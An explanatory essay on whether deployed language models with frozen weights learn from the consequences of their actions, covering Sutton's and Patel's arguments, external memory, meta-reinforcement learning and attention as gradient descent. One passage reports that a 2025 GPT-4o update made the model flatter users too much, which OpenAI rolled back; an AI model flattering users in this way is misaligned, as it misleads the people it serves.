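# Whether deployed language models learn from the consequences of their actions

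## What learning from consequences involves, and what freezes at release

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the small piece likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. So do AI agents, which let a model take actions such as searching a database, editing a file or issuing a payment. Developers train a model before releasing it, and most models stop changing internally once they are released. A person who makes a serious mistake at work will usually handle the next such case differently. Researchers disagree about whether a released language model does anything similar.

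A deployed language model will often change course within a conversation once someone corrects it. Software can save notes from one task and supply them for the next, and developers train newer models partly on records of how people used older ones. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of how a system can learn from reward), is nonetheless among the critics who conclude that such models never learn from being wrong. Whether these processes count as learning from consequences depends on what has to happen between a mistake and its correction, and on which part of the system is meant.

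### The life of a model

The model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how it responds to any input, stop changing at release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains how training sets them, using the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's completions are largely random. Training then repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to fit the patterns in millions of sentences, until the model is likely to continue with "right", "around" or "back" rather than nonsense.

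This first stage, pretraining, gives the model its general command of language and most of its factual knowledge. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them using various signals and updates the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Such a rating is a reward, a number that scores an action or a whole attempt at a task. When the reward depends on how the attempt turned out, consequences shape the weights, but all of this happens before release.

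Deployment is the period after testing and release, when the model serves real users or does real tasks. Under Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model name that a programmer can request refers to one fixed set of weights for as long as the name exists, and an updated version gets a new name. Weights that stay fixed in this way are called frozen. A product name, however, can cover several sets of weights. In the year after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, it released five major updates to the model, each with new post-training, while users continued to see the name "GPT-4o". Each version had done its learning before it reached the public.

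Eventually the developer withdraws the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the models retired in 2026. Judging by the dates in their names, they had lasted between about a year (Claude Opus 4.1) and a little over two (Claude Haiku 3). Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models but stops serving them. Because the weights are frozen, a model's knowledge also goes out of date while it is in service. Claude Fable 5's training data runs to January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and the company will not retire the model before June 2027. By then at least sixteen months of events will be missing from its training data.

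### Where experience can leave a trace

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. For a language model it can be written

π(a | c; θ)

which stands for the probability of action *a*, given the context *c* and the weights θ. An action is any output, whether a sentence to a customer or a command to a payment system. The context is all the text the model can read while producing its next output: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the results of database searches, any documents that software has added. It has a maximum length, the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* likens to a working memory.

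In the formula, experience can change what the model does later only by changing θ or what goes into *c*. OpenAI changed both in April 2025, after an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users too much. On a Sunday night it edited the system prompt, which altered *c* and softened the behaviour quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which replaced θ and took about 24 hours.

When θ is frozen, only *c* remains. A change in behaviour that comes from the context while the weights stay the same goes by the name of in-context learning. Anything that is to survive from one conversation to another must sit somewhere outside the model in the meantime, in what is called external memory: notes, records or rules that software stores and places in the context on later tasks. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents improve over a series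 of professional assignments, puts this in one equation. An experience *e* takes the learner from its present weights and stored state *s* to new ones:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

where U is whatever procedure does the updating. For an agent with frozen weights the right-hand side yields (θ, s′), and only the stored state moves. Even then the new state has no effect until some of it reaches *c*. A file of excellent lessons that the agent never opens leaves π exactly as it was.

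A deployed system's behaviour can change without the model having learned, for two reasons. First, models usually pick their outputs with some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers. If π(refund | c; θ) is 0.3 for some request, the model will grant about three in ten identical requests, and a refusal on Tuesday after a refund on Monday is not evidence of learning. Learning would change the 0.3 itself. Second, a deployed system contains more than a model. Anthropic notes that the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and samples the outputs can change while the weights stay fixed, with small effects on behaviour. A company could also program its payment system to block every late refund, which would stop bad refunds but leave the model as likely as before to approve them.

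### From an action to a better action

Learning from consequences, in the sense at issue here, takes five steps:

1. The system acts.
2. The outcome of the action reaches the system.
3. The outcome is credited to the action that caused it.
4. Something changes, and the change lasts.
5. Later behaviour improves as a result.

Learning from consequences is hard mostly because outcomes often arrive late or reach someone else, and when they do arrive, they may carry little information. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, an agent may take many actions on an assignment, and each earns a reward of zero except a passing submission, which earns one. An agent that fails learns that something was wrong. In one of the benchmark's two settings, it also learns which broad category of requirements it failed and gets a second try, but the individual requirements stay hidden.

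Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this difference in feedback in *Learning on the Job*. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, and they gave that system to a simulated bank's customer-service agent with frozen weights. In one condition, the agent received only a verdict of correct or incorrect after each episode (one complete attempt at a task, from the request to the outcome). In the other, it also received, after a failure, the correct sequence of actions and a computed comparison between that sequence and its own. The comparison completes much of step 3, since it shows where the two sequences differ. With the verdict alone, the agent had to work out the cause itself and couldn't check what it should have done instead, so the researchers let it record only what to avoid after a failure.

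That restriction also guards against cases where steps 1 to 4 all succeed but leave the system worse, as can happen when a lasting change rests on a wrong diagnosis. Step 5 therefore needs evidence from later cases, and a full notebook or an altered set of weights is not enough.

Systems that complete all five steps can still differ greatly in how long the change takes and whose experience causes it. A correction might alter the next sentence, the next day's work or next year's model. An agent may learn from its own mistake, from the mistakes of other copies of the same model, or from a training set that combines the records of many users. Someone who says that "the model learns from its mistakes" may mean any of these.

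### A refund that the rules forbid

Suppose a furniture shop runs a customer-service agent on a model it rents from a developer. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase. A customer wants to return a lamp bought 41 days ago and delivered 26 days ago. The agent looks up the order, reads the rule, counts from the delivery date by mistake, and issues the refund. The customer thanks it. Two days later, the shop's accountant finds the refund and marks it as an error.

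The first outcome to reach the agent was gratitude, which wrongly suggested that it had done well. What happens to the accountant's correction depends on how the shop and the developer built the system.

| Route | Steps completed | What changes | Time until behaviour changes | Whose experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | All five, until the conversation ends | *c* | Seconds after the correction | This agent's, in this chat |
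| Next customer, no memory | Step 1; any learning within the first chat is lost | Nothing | No change | Nobody's |
| Stored note | All five, if the agent finds and follows a correct note | External memory, then *c* | The next conversation | This shop's |
| Next training run | Step 1; the others only if the record and the verdict both get in | θ of a successor model | Weeks or months | Many users' |
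| Immediate weight update | All five, if the update works as intended | θ | The next conversation | This shop's |

**The same conversation.** This route requires somebody to catch the error early. Suppose a supervisor watching the chat writes that the 30 days run from purchase, and the customer then asks about a chair from the same order. The context now contains the earlier payment, the objection and the reason for it, so the probability of a second refund should fall sharply without any change to θ. The supervisor has supplied the outcome and identified the faulty step, so the model only has to apply the correction. It can do so only while the correction stays in the context. In a very long exchange, software may condense the earlier text to make room, and the summary can leave out the point about dates.

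Anthropic documents that Claude's programming interface is stateless by default, so each request must include the full conversation, and nothing else carries over. Without a memory system, the next customer's conversation therefore starts with the same standing instructions and weights as the first. If that customer's case matches the first, π(refund | c; θ) is also the same, no matter how well the agent took the supervisor's point an hour earlier. The accountant's verdict two days later can't change it either. This case best fits the critics' description.

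**A stored note.** Suppose the shop now adds an external memory. After the accountant's ruling, the agent gets a turn to reflect and writes a rule: when a customer asks for a refund, count the days from purchase, and refuse after 30. Anthropic offers a memory tool that lets Claude create and edit files that persist across conversations. Tablan and colleagues had their agent write rules in the same when-then form, but only after the episode ended, so that a confident mistake made mid-conversation could not enter the memory. The next time a customer asks for a late refund, the agent has to search its memory, find the rule and follow it. If it does, all five steps are complete, and other agents that share the memory benefit too. If it searches for "damaged lamp" and the search doesn't return the rule, step 5 fails.

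The accountant could also type the same rule into the agent's standing instructions. This would change *c* in much the same way, but a person would have diagnosed the mistake and recorded the rule. The shop as a whole would then have learned from the mistake, though it is less clear that the agent would have.

**The next training run.** Here the correction has to reach the developer, and by default it does not. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on conversations from its services for individuals unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* likewise lets individual users choose whether their data is used for training, and excludes commercial services. Some user data does reach the developer. Anthropic (2026) lists feedback, bug reports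 and data that users have explicitly permitted among the possible training sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Even if the shop opts in, a transcript alone would do little good and might do harm. It ends with a satisfied customer, while the accountant's verdict is in the shop's books. Unless someone attaches that verdict to the conversation, training could reward the mistake it was supposed to remove. The 30-day rule itself also doesn't belong in a general model's weights, because another shop using the same model may count from delivery. A habit of checking which date a deadline runs from would be useful everywhere. If training did instil that habit, it would appear in a successor with new weights, so the shop would benefit only once it switched, and the original model would keep making the mistake until it was retired.

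**An immediate weight update.** In the last case, the system responds to the accountant's ruling by changing θ so that the refund becomes less likely in similar cases. The next conversation needs no note and no search. This comes closest to what the critics ask for, an agent that updates itself from its mistakes as they happen. Anthropic's guarantee of fixed weights rules it out for the Claude models it serves, but a shop that ran a downloadable model on its own computers could try it. The shop would risk catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new, which Coleman, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025) call the core challenge of the field in *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning*. It would also be running a model that nobody had tested in exactly that form.

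Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, try to reduce that last problem. Many released models store each weight as a coarsely rounded value, and their method writes new knowledge only into the gap that the rounding leaves, so rounding the weights again reproduces the released file exactly. The updated model still behaves differently from the tested one, as they acknowledge, but its operator can always restore the original. They used the method to add a body of facts. It is a way of carrying out step 4 and could in principle put the shop's rule into θ by the next morning, but somebody would still have to notice the payment and work out that the agent had counted from the wrong day.

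## The argument that a model with frozen weights does not learn

Richard Sutton would count a correction to the furniture shop's agent as learning only if it changed the agent's weights. He argued this in September 2025 in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, and again in August 2026, with his former student Khurram Javed, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. By the second interview, Sutton and Javed had founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, so they have a commercial stake in the answer. Patel disputed much of Sutton's reasoning, but he had been making a related complaint for months on practical grounds.

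### Surprise, goals and feedback

Sutton starts from the idea that acting and learning go on together. In his view, an agent senses, acts and receives reward throughout its life, and intelligence consists of changing its actions to increase the reward. The agent's knowledge is about this stream of experience, such as what will happen if it takes a certain action, and it can check that knowledge against what happens next. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning", because learning that stopped would have made no sense.

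Sutton told Patel that a released language model doesn't fit this picture because nothing that happens in use can surprise it. Patel objected that you can ask a model to predict what a user will probably say next. Sutton replied that the model is only answering a question, because it doesn't adjust when something else happens, as an agent that really predicts would. Patel then pointed out that models train by guessing the next token (the small piece of text a model produces at each step) and updating on their errors. Sutton considers this a prediction about the wrong thing, because the next token is the model's own action, learned from what people wrote. The surprise he means is about what the world does in response to an action.

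Sutton also holds that a conversation gives the model nothing to learn from. The model gets no feedback on what it should have said, and he argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings more reward. Because he sees no such standard for language models, he rejects the common view that pretraining gives them prior knowledge for experience to refine. He considers prior knowledge a first guess at the truth, which requires a standard for what is true.

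This premise is weaker than the one about surprise. It describes pretraining fairly well, but developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Sutton granted that such training in some way gives a model the goal of finding a proof. He set mathematics aside because its consequences can be computed, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. The amount of feedback a deployed model gets depends on its job. A coding agent that runs tests can find out within seconds whether its change works. The refund agent never received the accountant's ruling, so it could not have learned from it even if its weights had been changeable.

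Late feedback need not defeat the kind of agent Sutton wants. Patel asked how an AI could learn from a reward as distant as the sale of a company ten years after its founding. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, a method he invented, in which the agent keeps a running estimate *V* of how well things will turn out. In its simplest form, the agent computes after each step

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

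where *r* is any reward it received on that step, and *s* and *s′* are the situations before and after. Capturing a piece in chess earns nothing in itself, but it raises the estimated chance of winning. δ is then positive, and the agent immediately becomes more likely to make that move in similar positions. A frozen model may well write "this is going badly" halfway through a task, and it may change its plan as a result, but its weights will be the same when the next task begins.

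### A world too big to teach in advance

None of this shows that a model needs to learn in use, since a developer might train it so thoroughly that nothing important was left to learn. Sutton's answer is the big world hypothesis, which he and Javed set out in a 2024 paper. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the hypothesis as saying that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Faster computers will not close the gap, because the world grows more complex along with them. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the world must be bigger than any agent because it contains many other agents. Javed added that two of the largest systems in existence could not fully model each other, since each is as complex as the other.

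Sutton told Patel that this is why people take a while to become useful at work. They have to learn about their own part of the world, including what their colleagues like "as opposed to what average people like", and nobody could have taught them all of it beforehand. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), Sutton's earlier research programme, aimed at long-lived agents in a world vastly more complex than they are. Such an agent can't store everything it encounters. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) conclude that its designers must give it good ways of choosing what to take in, what to keep and what to drop.

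The hypothesis makes continued learning necessary, not just useful, because a small agent has to rely on approximations, and the best approximation for the whole world may be a bad one for the part the agent is in. Suppose half of a world is white and half is black, and an agent spends long stretches in each. It can store only one number, *p*, its predicted probability that the next thing it sees will be black, and its loss at each step is the square of its error. If *p* must stay fixed, the best value is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 at every step. If the agent can instead move *p* halfway towards each new observation, its losses after crossing from white into black are about 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and so on, which add up to 1.33. Over a stretch of 100 steps, that averages 0.013 per step, roughly a nineteenth of the fixed agent's loss, even though the world never changes.

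Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, showed that an agent that kept adjusting could beat one that settled on a fixed solution, first on a black-and-white problem they devised and then on the board game Go. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, explains that the advantage arises because experience tends to stay consistent over short periods. What an agent sees now is a good guide to what it will see next, so forgetting older experience can improve its predictions.

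But the toy world also shows a gap in the argument. If the agent receives the last colour it saw as an input, it can follow the fixed rule "predict that colour again". It then incurs a loss of 1 at each crossing and 0 in between, which beats the agent that keeps adjusting *p*. Only the rule's input changes, just as only *c* changes for a frozen language model. A small agent in a big world does have to retain something from recent experience, but it could keep this in its context or notes. To show that the weights must change, Sutton would also need to show that an agent's working life produces more than context and notes can hold, or things that they can't hold at all.

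*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) goes further by constructing a setting in which any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. The paper treats the environment as an unlimited computer, such as Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that turn black or white according to their neighbours), and the agent as a finite program running inside it. However large the agent gets, its environment is larger. But part of the result comes from how the paper scores agents. Its measure, interactivity, is higher for behaviour that grows more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past. In the experiments, interactivity is computed as the reduction in prediction error compared with an agent that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops scores zero by construction. The furniture shop wants correct refunds, which is a different target. The paper's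 formal agent also has a single internal state that it updates. The paper suggests treating that state as a network's parameters, but a frozen model's file of notes would fit the definition too.

Some researchers doubt the premise. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts it with the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, on which different models converge on the same picture of reality as they improve. If that is right, an agent trained in a rich enough set of simulated worlds should cope with the real one straight away. Sutton and Javed reply that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. Even an agent that understood perfectly how shops work would not know which date this shop counts from, though its understanding would help it apply the rule correctly once it had read it.

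### The new employee

Patel (2025), in a June essay on how soon AI might do most office work, argues from experience rather than from a theory of intelligence. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy his podcast's transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, which he thought impressive, but objected that they didn't improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, and he had no comparable way to help a model improve.

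He compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing detailed instructions for the next student, who has never played either. Nobody learns to play that way, however good the instructions become.

Patel accepts that models improve within a session. When he wrote essays with one, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. Even with a summary of the session, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation the two had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any office work.

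In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that developers were spending heavily on practice environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this money would be wasted if models were about to learn such skills on the job. The inference is shaky for common tools because, as he concedes, it makes sense to teach those once for everybody. It is stronger for skills specific to one workplace. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model for that. But the training would fit one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and her next small task would need more training.

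Patel's other practical point concerns computing power. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), he restated Sutton's position as strongly as he could. He wrote that most of the computing that goes into a language model is used to run it in deployment, when it learns nothing. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) put deployment's share at 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first concerns a single model and the second covers everything a laboratory does, including research. The loss of information bothers Patel most, because it becomes clear only in deployment what people use a model for and which mistakes it tends to make.

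### Replies from context, memory and pretraining

The most direct reply is that models do react to surprise. Patel told Sutton that a model working on a mathematics problem will often notice that its approach is wrong, say so and start again. Sutton repeated that models make no changes based on what happens. Javed gave a more precise answer when he told Sequoia Capital that context does change a model's state, and that the model has already learned to use that state for its next prediction, but that it isn't learning anything new. He accepts that some knowledge can live in context, provided the weights can change as well. His example is people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet, which means revising something that had been true all their lives. Experiments could test whether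 text in a context can overturn habits that deep.

One could also make the context much longer. Patel takes this idea seriously in his June 2026 essay, reasoning that if a new employee needs six months to become useful, six months of work might fit into the context window. He doubts that this will be enough, partly because models tend to do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on, and partly because of the memory required. In Llama 3 70B, an older model that he uses as a reference, each token of context adds 320 kilobytes of working data. An agent that took in 30,000 tokens on each of 125 working days would need about 1.2 terabytes for one job at one company, more than eight times the size of the model's weights. Newer designs need less memory, and Patel does not think that architecture is the main obstacle.

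He thinks the harder problem is that updating the weights takes far more examples than one job supplies. Unlike most models, Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers, keeps learning after release, but it learns a single objective from over 400 million requests a day.

Other critics of Patel think that better record-keeping will be enough. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls continual learning as Patel presents it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argues that a model given every past post, with its topic and audience figures, could easily make useful suggestions about the next one. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly predicts that stored notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at handling them. But it also reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple,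 while Claude ignored it. Neither argument fully answers the saxophone objection, which is that some skills can't be written down.

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's June 2025 essay, denied that people learn in a fundamentally different way. In his view, people notice that something went well or badly and update on it, and reinforcement learning could do the same. Current models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree, and both are improving. He also thought that something other than learning on the job was holding models back in most useful work. A forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027* accepted more of Patel's diagnosis but put the even-odds date at the end of 2028, arguing that AI would by then be speeding up AI research. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever,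 a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

Patel thinks pretrained models are the starting point for agents that learn from experience, and so for the "era of experience" described in David Silver and Sutton's essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Reinforcement learning has produced models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but only because pretraining on human text had already made them able to get some answers right. He compares human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were necessary for reaching solar panels. AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games, beat AlphaGo, which had learned from them, but AlphaGo was already better than any person.

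Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle, but that in practice it always has been, because researchers get locked into it and lose to those whose methods scale. A year later, Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, and that the only big disagreement was over whether learning should stop afterwards. He still would not start from an existing model, but his objection was largely about engineering. The algorithms that Oak Lab proposes have to learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge, so he would train a new model from scratch.

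### Which claims evidence can settle

Part of the dispute is about what "learning" means. When an interviewer from Sequoia Capital pointed out that assistants store memories about her and learn in context, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." If learning means a change in the weights, then no frozen model learns, and no experiment could show otherwise. But that definition doesn't help the furniture shop predict whether its agent will make the same mistake tomorrow. Sutton himself describes intelligence as altering one's actions to increase reward, without mentioning weights. By that standard, an agent that reads its note and refuses the next late refund has learned something. Weight changes can also make an agent worse, as when they result from a customer thanking it for a mistaken payment.

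Apart from the word, the two sides make claims that experiments or records of use could test:

1. **An unexpected outcome changes what a model does next, even if nobody explains the mistake.** Sutton denies this. A fair test would show the model the outcome without a diagnosis, and then check whether its later choices improve.
2. **Notes can sustain improvement over months.** An agent with a memory might keep getting better, as a good employee does, or it might level off after a week. Telling these apart takes a long series of tasks, with and without the memory.
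3. **Some skills can't be passed on in writing.** If Patel is right about the saxophone, an agent that trains on its experience should outperform one that only reads notes about the same experience, at least on some tasks.
4. **Local experience stays valuable as general models improve.** On the big world hypothesis, an agent with six months at the shop should keep a clear lead over a fresh copy of each new model. If the lead shrinks with each generation, training in advance covers more of the world than Sutton and Javed allow.
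5. **One user's experience is enough to improve a model's weights without damaging its other abilities.** Javed says that existing algorithms can't do this and that new ones will.
6. **A pretrained language model is a good base for an agent that goes on learning.** Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake it. To test that, someone has to build a serious rival, and in August 2026 he described the learning algorithms it would need as work for the next couple of years.

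## How a network with fixed weights can still run a learning algorithm

By 2016, two groups of researchers had built small networks that kept improving at new problems, by trial and error, after their weights had stopped changing. Training had given these networks a learning procedure, and they stored what they learned in their changing internal state rather than in their weights. They are counterexamples to Sutton's view that fixed weights prove a model isn't learning.

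### Two slot machines

Both groups started with bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. An agent has several arms to choose from, and each pays out with its own fixed probability, which the agent doesn't know. The agent tries to win as often as it can in a limited number of pulls.

Suppose there are two arms, A and B, and the agent starts by treating every payout probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After *w* wins and *l* losses on an arm, its estimate of that arm's payout probability is

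(w + 1) / (w + l + 2)

so both estimates start at 1/2. Let the agent follow one rule throughout: pull the arm with the higher estimate, and toss a coin if they are equal. Eight pulls might go like this:

| Pull | Arm | Result | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (coin toss) | Win | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | A | Loss | 2/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | A (coin toss) | Loss | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| 4 | B | Loss | 2/5 | 1/3 |
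| 5 | A | Loss | 2/6 | 1/3 |
| 6 | B (coin toss) | Win | 2/6 | 2/4 |
| 7 | B | Win | 2/6 | 3/5 |
| 8 | B | Win | 2/6 | 4/6 |

With one win and three losses on A, and three wins and one loss on B, the agent now prefers B. Its rule hasn't changed, only its record of wins and losses. Erasing that record would return both estimates to 1/2 and make the next pull a coin toss again. In the notation π(a | c; θ), the rule is in θ and the record is in *c*.

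The agent left A after the third pull because of A's poor results, without anyone telling it what it had done wrong. But its rule is flawed, because the agent can abandon a good arm after a little bad luck and never go back. A better rule would have the agent sometimes try the arm that looks worse, and the 2016 experiments showed that training can find such a rule.

### Training a network to explore

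*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step, the network received its last action and the reward that followed. It played one bandit for a fixed number of pulls, then the researchers wiped the hidden state and gave the network a new bandit with new payout probabilities. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights to increase the total reward from each bandit.

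The better arm differs from bandit to bandit, so a network that always pulled A would earn little. The weights that earn the most reward make the network try the arms, keep track of the results in its hidden state and settle on the better one. The network also learns to explore without any special instruction, because what it learns from an early pull can increase its reward from later ones. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning. Duan and colleagues describe it as a slow algorithm that produces a fast one, with the fast algorithm stored in the weights and its progress on the current problem stored in the hidden state.

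They tested the trained networks on 1,000 new bandits in each setting. The table gives the average wins for some of these settings. "Greedy" is close to the rule in the example above, and the Gittins index is a method that is optimal for a closely related version of the problem.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
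| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network fell clearly short of the Gittins index only in the largest setting. When Duan and colleagues trained the same type of network to imitate the Gittins index, it did as well as the index. So a network of that size with fixed weights could run a good enough algorithm, but the slow training had not produced it.

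Wang and colleagues set the learning rate to zero before testing, so the weights could not change. Their network had only 48 hidden units and had trained on 20,000 two-armed bandits. On new bandits, it beat two standard methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but not the Gittins index. The network did no better than chance when they removed the reward from its inputs, which shows that the improvement came from the outcomes of its own actions.

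They also built a bandit with eleven arms, one of which paid very little, but the amount showed which other arm paid the most. The network learned to pull this arm first, despite the low payout, and then stay with the best one. In another experiment, the payout probabilities drifted slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the frozen network gave more weight to recent results when the drift was fast. Sutton argues that an agent in a big world has to keep adjusting. This agent did so, and changed how quickly it adjusted, while its weights stayed the same.

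One such network is enough to show that fixed weights don't rule out learning. It is weaker evidence about language models, because developers don't build chatbots by training them on thousands of slot-machine tasks.

### Learning to improve by imitating improvement

Pretraining involves only prediction, with no reward. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that prediction can also produce a transformer that learns by trial and error, given suitable training data. Most language models are transformers.

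They first ran a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved the history of each run, from the first poor attempts to mastery. Then they trained the transformer to predict each next action from the actions, observations and rewards before it. Since the agent in the data keeps improving, the transformer has to predict actions slightly better than the earlier ones. Finally, they froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks, and its own attempts filled its context.

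In one task, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a dark room of nine by nine squares. The key and door can be placed in 81 × 81 = 6,561 ways, and the training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The frozen transformer still reached near-optimal performance on mostly unseen layouts, and it needed fewer attempts than the algorithm that had produced its training data.

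The researchers trained a second transformer only on the actions of agents that had already mastered their tasks, and it mostly failed to explore or improve. They also gave both transformers a record of a mediocre agent's play to start from. The one trained on experts continued at roughly that level, while the one trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal.

The comparison partly supports Sutton's complaint about imitation, because much human writing is finished work that leaves out the failed attempts. But other text records people trying something, finding that it doesn't work and fixing it, and a model that predicts such text well may learn some of that ability.

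The transformer also needed a context long enough to cover two to four complete episodes. That is easy in a dark room, where an episode of the key-and-door task lasts 50 steps, but Laskin and colleagues named long episodes as the method's main limitation. In the furniture shop, the context would have to run from the mistaken refund to the accountant's ruling two days later.

### Attention as a step of gradient descent

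The experiments so far show that a frozen network can learn, but not what happens inside it. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) worked out one possible mechanism exactly in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, measures the error, finds the direction in which each weight should move to reduce it, and moves each weight slightly in that direction.

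Suppose the context contains *N* examples, each an input *x* with its correct answer *y*, followed by a query *x*_q whose answer is missing. The simplest model to fit is a linear one, which predicts *w* · *x*, where *w* is a list of weights. (The dot means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) The usual measure of error is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w · x_i − y_i)²

and one step of gradient descent with step size η changes *w* to

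w − (η/N) Σ (w · x_i − y_i) x_i

If *w* starts at zero, the first term and the prediction inside the brackets both vanish. That leaves w = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i, so the prediction for the query is

(η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x_q)

This is the same sum that a transformer's attention can compute. Attention compares the current item's "query" with each earlier item's "key", then adds up the earlier items' "values", weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Here the keys are the inputs x_i, the values are the answers y_i, and the match is measured by a dot product. A single layer of attention can therefore give the answer that one step of training would have given, without any change to the network's weights.

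Suppose the two examples are x₁ = (1, 0) with y₁ = 2 and x₂ = (0, 1) with y₂ = 4, the query is (1, 1), and η = 1. Each input's dot product with the query is 1, so the prediction is (1/2)(2 × 1 + 4 × 1) = 3. One step of gradient descent moves *w* from (0, 0) to (1, 2), which gives the same prediction, since (1, 2) · (1, 1) = 3.

The weights that fit both examples are (2, 4), which give 6, so one step has gone halfway. A second layer can take another step, but it has no *w* to update. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the first layer instead changes the data by subtracting from each answer the part already explained. This leaves 1 and 2 in place of 2 and 4. The second layer computes the same sum on these remainders and adds 1.5, for a total of 4.5. A third layer would reach 5.25. A larger step size of η = 2 would have reached 6 in one step, and training on many problems of one kind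 can find a step size that suits them.

### What trained models turn out to do

The construction simplifies ordinary attention by leaving out the softmax, the step that turns the matches into positive proportions adding up to one. It also assumes that each input and its answer share a single token and that the starting weights are near zero, and it uses hand-chosen weights for the transformer itself.

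Von Oswald and colleagues then checked whether training would find the same solution. When they trained one layer of this simplified attention on random linear problems, its weights matched the hand-made ones after rescaling. Deeper networks outperformed ordinary gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was looser with the softmax restored. When inputs and answers came as separate tokens, a two-layer network first learned to copy each answer next to its input, then performed one step of gradient descent. The researchers limited their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems.

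Later work on such problems confirmed that training finds real algorithms, though often not the textbook ones. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studied which algorithm training arrives at. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), it found that the best transformer takes a preconditioned step of gradient descent, one adjusted to go further in some directions than in others. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025), researchers trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of a table of numbers, then extracted a two-line update rule that reproduced what every layer was computing.

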